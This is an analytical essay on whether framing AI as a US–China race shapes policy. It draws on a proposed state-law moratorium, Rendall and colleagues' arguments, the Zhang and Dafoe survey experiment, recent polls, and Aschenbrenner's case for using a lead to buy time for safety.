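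The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so the fear of losing to China did not override every other concern in Washington.

The argument continued in September 2026, when Trump played down calls for a slowdown in AI and declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The commentary *Against the new space race* objects that comparisons with the 1960s present technology as a contest with one winner and put pressure on governments to regulate less.

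Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three false assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. His best evidence is against the first. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a government may give up lasting protections for a lead that soon disappears. His evidence against the second is less convincing for AI, because much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation is about environmental regulation.

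Even if the Regulation Sacrifice is a bad idea, it may not be why governments dropped their rules. Companies wanted fewer rules whether or not China was close behind, and before R1 existed, Trump's party had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Race framing probably mattered most to legislators who had no strong view of AI regulation but did not want to seem weak on China.

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had urged Washington to compete harder, have since worried about where this leads. In a 2025 paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they compared a future AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind.

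### Reasons to doubt the effect

AI capabilities may explain policy better than race rhetoric does. The administration that called AI a race changed course because Claude Mythos had shown how well a model could attack software, and it arranged to examine powerful models before their release. If race framing had controlled its decisions, the administration would have left American developers alone.

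This is a good argument against the view that framing alone determines policy, but a weaker one against the view that framing has some effect, because officials still have to decide what a capability means. For example, people in Washington drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same information about R1.

Governments have also spent much less than their speeches suggest, as with the European gigafactories and India's AI mission. If they believed that coming second would be disastrous, they would probably have spent more.

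Low public spending is weaker evidence against racing in the United States, where companies supply most of the money. Faster permits and fewer rules would not show up as a large item in the federal budget, so anyone who looks only at appropriations could miss most American racing.

The US government's loosening of chip controls is also hard to reconcile with a determined race. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. But for officials who want the world to use American technology, selling chips to China is part of the race. Chip sales are better evidence of how much the government wants to slow China than of whether it is speeding up AI development at home.

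### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also think China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to get there first, "at any rate in public".

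China's main policy documents stress adoption and barely mention AGI, which supports the view that its government is not racing to build AGI. The government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in useful AI, and it can want that without trying to be the first to build AGI.

People who think China is racing can point to DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI and has met China's leaders. They can also point to the very large computing clusters that AI Plus calls for and the reported travel limits on AI researchers. Chinese discussion of superintelligence has also become more open, according to an October 2025 NBC News report cited by Rendall and colleagues.

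OpenAI went further in its March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by Abiri, saying the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 AI plan also uses 2030 as a target date, but it set no date for AGI.

The absence of AGI from official documents is weak evidence that there is no secret programme, since the Manhattan Project did not appear in public plans either. But an AGI project would need enormous numbers of chips, and Chinese officials have urged companies to choose Chinese chips over American ones even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. A government racing to build AGI would more likely buy every good chip it could get. China's behaviour fits a slower plan to stop depending on the United States.

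The argument from secrecy is getting weaker. China's proposed export controls, the American shutdown of June 2026 and Washington's unpublished testing framework suggest that both countries have started to treat AI as something to guard, though neither is close to the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues are probably right that China was not racing to AGI in late 2026. Their prediction that American race talk could push it to start is plausible but unproven. Chinese leaders have heard this talk for nine years, and their published plans still favour adoption. That suggests they respond more to American actions than to political rhetoric, so a large American AGI programme would provoke them much more than another speech.

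Rendall and colleagues describe three ways such a race could go badly: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they built. War might break out over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack the other's data centres today, partly because leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. If so, leaders also have less reason to race towards it, but that would change as the technology began to look real.

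### A survey experiment on race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest to testing the effect of race messages directly. Their study, published in 2019 by the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults recruited by the polling company YouGov in 2018. All of them read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned them to four groups.

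The control group read nothing more. The nationalist message said that some military and industry leaders wanted much more investment to keep the United States ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project and said China was on a path to "getting there first".

The war-risk message warned that the two countries might cause catastrophic accidents by deploying military AI they did not fully understand. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that AI could benefit the world if people managed it properly.

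Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

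| Message | Readers | Agreed on investing | Average score, investing | Agreed on cooperating | Average score, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

The averages in the table were calculated from the published answers. Each "don't know" counts as the overall average, as it did in Zhang and Dafoe's analysis.

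Only the war-risk message had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points, from 49 to 46 percent. The 27 percent is the fall in the average score, about 0.17 points before rounding, divided by the control group's average of 0.61. If the same answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5 percent. The message had a small effect, mostly by moving some people from strong agreement to weaker agreement or disagreement.

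Even this result may be partly luck. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements. A rough calculation from their tables gives about a one in ten chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look this strong if no message had any effect. Oddly, the common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but left support for investment almost unchanged. Perhaps Hawking's optimism cancelled out the warning, or perhaps people were responding to Musk's talk of a world war instead.

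The nationalist message, the most relevant to race framing, did not increase support for military AI. Average support was slightly lower than in the control group, and the sample was large enough to show that a big increase was very unlikely.

But the experiment is seriously limited as a test of race framing because every group, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning. It could measure only what the nationalist message added for people who had already been told there was a race. A better test would include a group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

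Support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperating with China, at −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. The correlation was slightly more negative, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message. Most Americans apparently did not think they had to choose between the two policies, although each statement mentioned the policy's possible drawbacks.

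### Newer evidence from the public

A more recent experiment found that talk of a Chinese threat can affect what people want the government to do. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. Some read a warning from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies. They then wrote down what they thought of it. The control group did neither.

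Whoever it came from, the warning raised support in both parties for tougher policies: more military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with it, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. Yet people who read the warning did not rate China as significantly more threatening than the control group did. The warning may have brought existing worries to mind instead of creating new ones.

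Yeung and Xu did not ask about AI, so their experiment can't replace Zhang and Dafoe's. It suggests that the nationalist message failed in the earlier study partly because of that study's design, since Yeung and Xu's control group, unlike Zhang and Dafoe's, had not read about an arms race just beforehand. Attitudes to China had also hardened between 2018 and 2023, and writing about a message probably makes a stronger impression than reading it.

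Other surveys support parts of the security dilemma. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on other countries developing them first. That reaction would keep a race going once it had started, though it also suggests that many people would not want to start one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk message had the opposite effect, so warning people about AI may not reduce their support for its military use. The effect may depend on whether they blame the technology, the race or the other side.

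### What the polls ask

Recent polls seem to disagree about whether Americans want to win an AI race, mostly because their questions differ. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) says that the public broadly agrees with the White House about the need to win. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports on a survey by the polling company Change Research in which voters put safety first. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that the public cares about American leadership but is less emphatic about it.

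| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or higher; 37% chose 10 |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules for AI, even if that potentially means ceding the lead to China? | a majority chose stricter rules |
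| Pew | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |

RAND and Pew asked about leadership without mentioning a tradeoff, and most people will say that leading is good if they don't have to give anything up for it. RAND infers that Americans think winning "should be a top national priority", but it did not ask them to compare AI with any other priority. When Change Research named a tradeoff, most voters preferred the rules.

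Change Research's polling shows that people can want both to stay ahead of China and to regulate AI more strictly. In March 2025 it surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and majorities wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups. That poll should be read with more caution because the coalition wants protection from AI companies. Support for rules also extends beyond the United States. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even the less popular designs for AI regulation scored above the middle of a seven-point scale.

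Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent thought they were equal, and a third were not sure. The best American models were still somewhat ahead. The Center for the Governance of AI had found a milder version of this perception in 2018, so it wasn't simply a reaction to DeepSeek. The center asked some people about American AI research and others about China's. Of those asked about American research, 46 percent rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent of those asked about Chinese research.

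In a sense, many Americans already believe the bad news that a Sputnik moment is supposed to deliver, but they have not demanded a crash programme regardless of cost. Only 34 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of people aged 65 or over.

### Why officials may react differently

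Public opinion is weak evidence about how race framing affects governments. A survey respondent reads one paragraph from a stranger and gives an answer that has no personal consequences. An official may hear the same message for years from colleagues, companies and legislators, and may win a larger budget or a better job by acting on it. This could make officials more responsive to race framing than the public.

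It could also make them less responsive. Officials see intelligence reports, as Eisenhower did in 1957, and have advisers who can tell them when a claim about China is exaggerated. An experiment on officials would be much more useful than another poll of the public. It would be hard to run with cabinet secretaries, but CivicPulse's surveys of local officials before and after ChatGPT's release show that researchers can reach at least some people in government.

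Voters still limit what officials can do. If most Americans prefer rules to a lead over China, a politician takes some risk by opposing all AI regulation in the name of the race. But chip controls and research budgets rarely decide elections, so officials have a lot of freedom on those issues. The public was also fairly calm after Sputnik in 1957, but Congress acted anyway.

### Can competition pay for safety?

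Some people argue that competition can make AI safer. One version of the argument is that governments will pay for testing once they see AI as important to national power. Britain's 2023 taskforce is an example. The government funded it for competitive reasons, and the money ended up paying for safety work.

That case only partly supports the argument. Race framing may have helped secure the money, but warnings about dangerous AI better explain why the taskforce changed its purpose. A government that cared only about catching up would have spent the money on models.

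The more ambitious version is that a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay on beating China to AGI that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. A country only just ahead can't do this, because any pause would put it behind. Aschenbrenner also hoped the United States could use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

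Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on too many things going well. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking, and then accept American rules or lose to American power. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

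The plan also lets a country pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and racing can shrink that lead by making the rival go faster. If the best American models are only months ahead, the United States can use at most those months for extra caution, and fewer if it wants to stay in front. The people most worried about losing the lead are also the least likely to want to use it for caution.

The events of mid-2026 are modest evidence in Aschenbrenner's favour. The government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks and delayed the broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by almost as long, although Chinese developers were close behind. An administration that talked constantly about winning was willing to give up a little time, but it has not shown that it would give up six months, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

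Rivals can also share safety research without ending their competition. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident or in the wrong hands. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its systems. They want the United States to publish ways of keeping AI under control even if China offers nothing in return. But a method for making a model follow its developers' wishes may also make the model more useful, so officials who believe they are in a race may prefer to keep the method secret.
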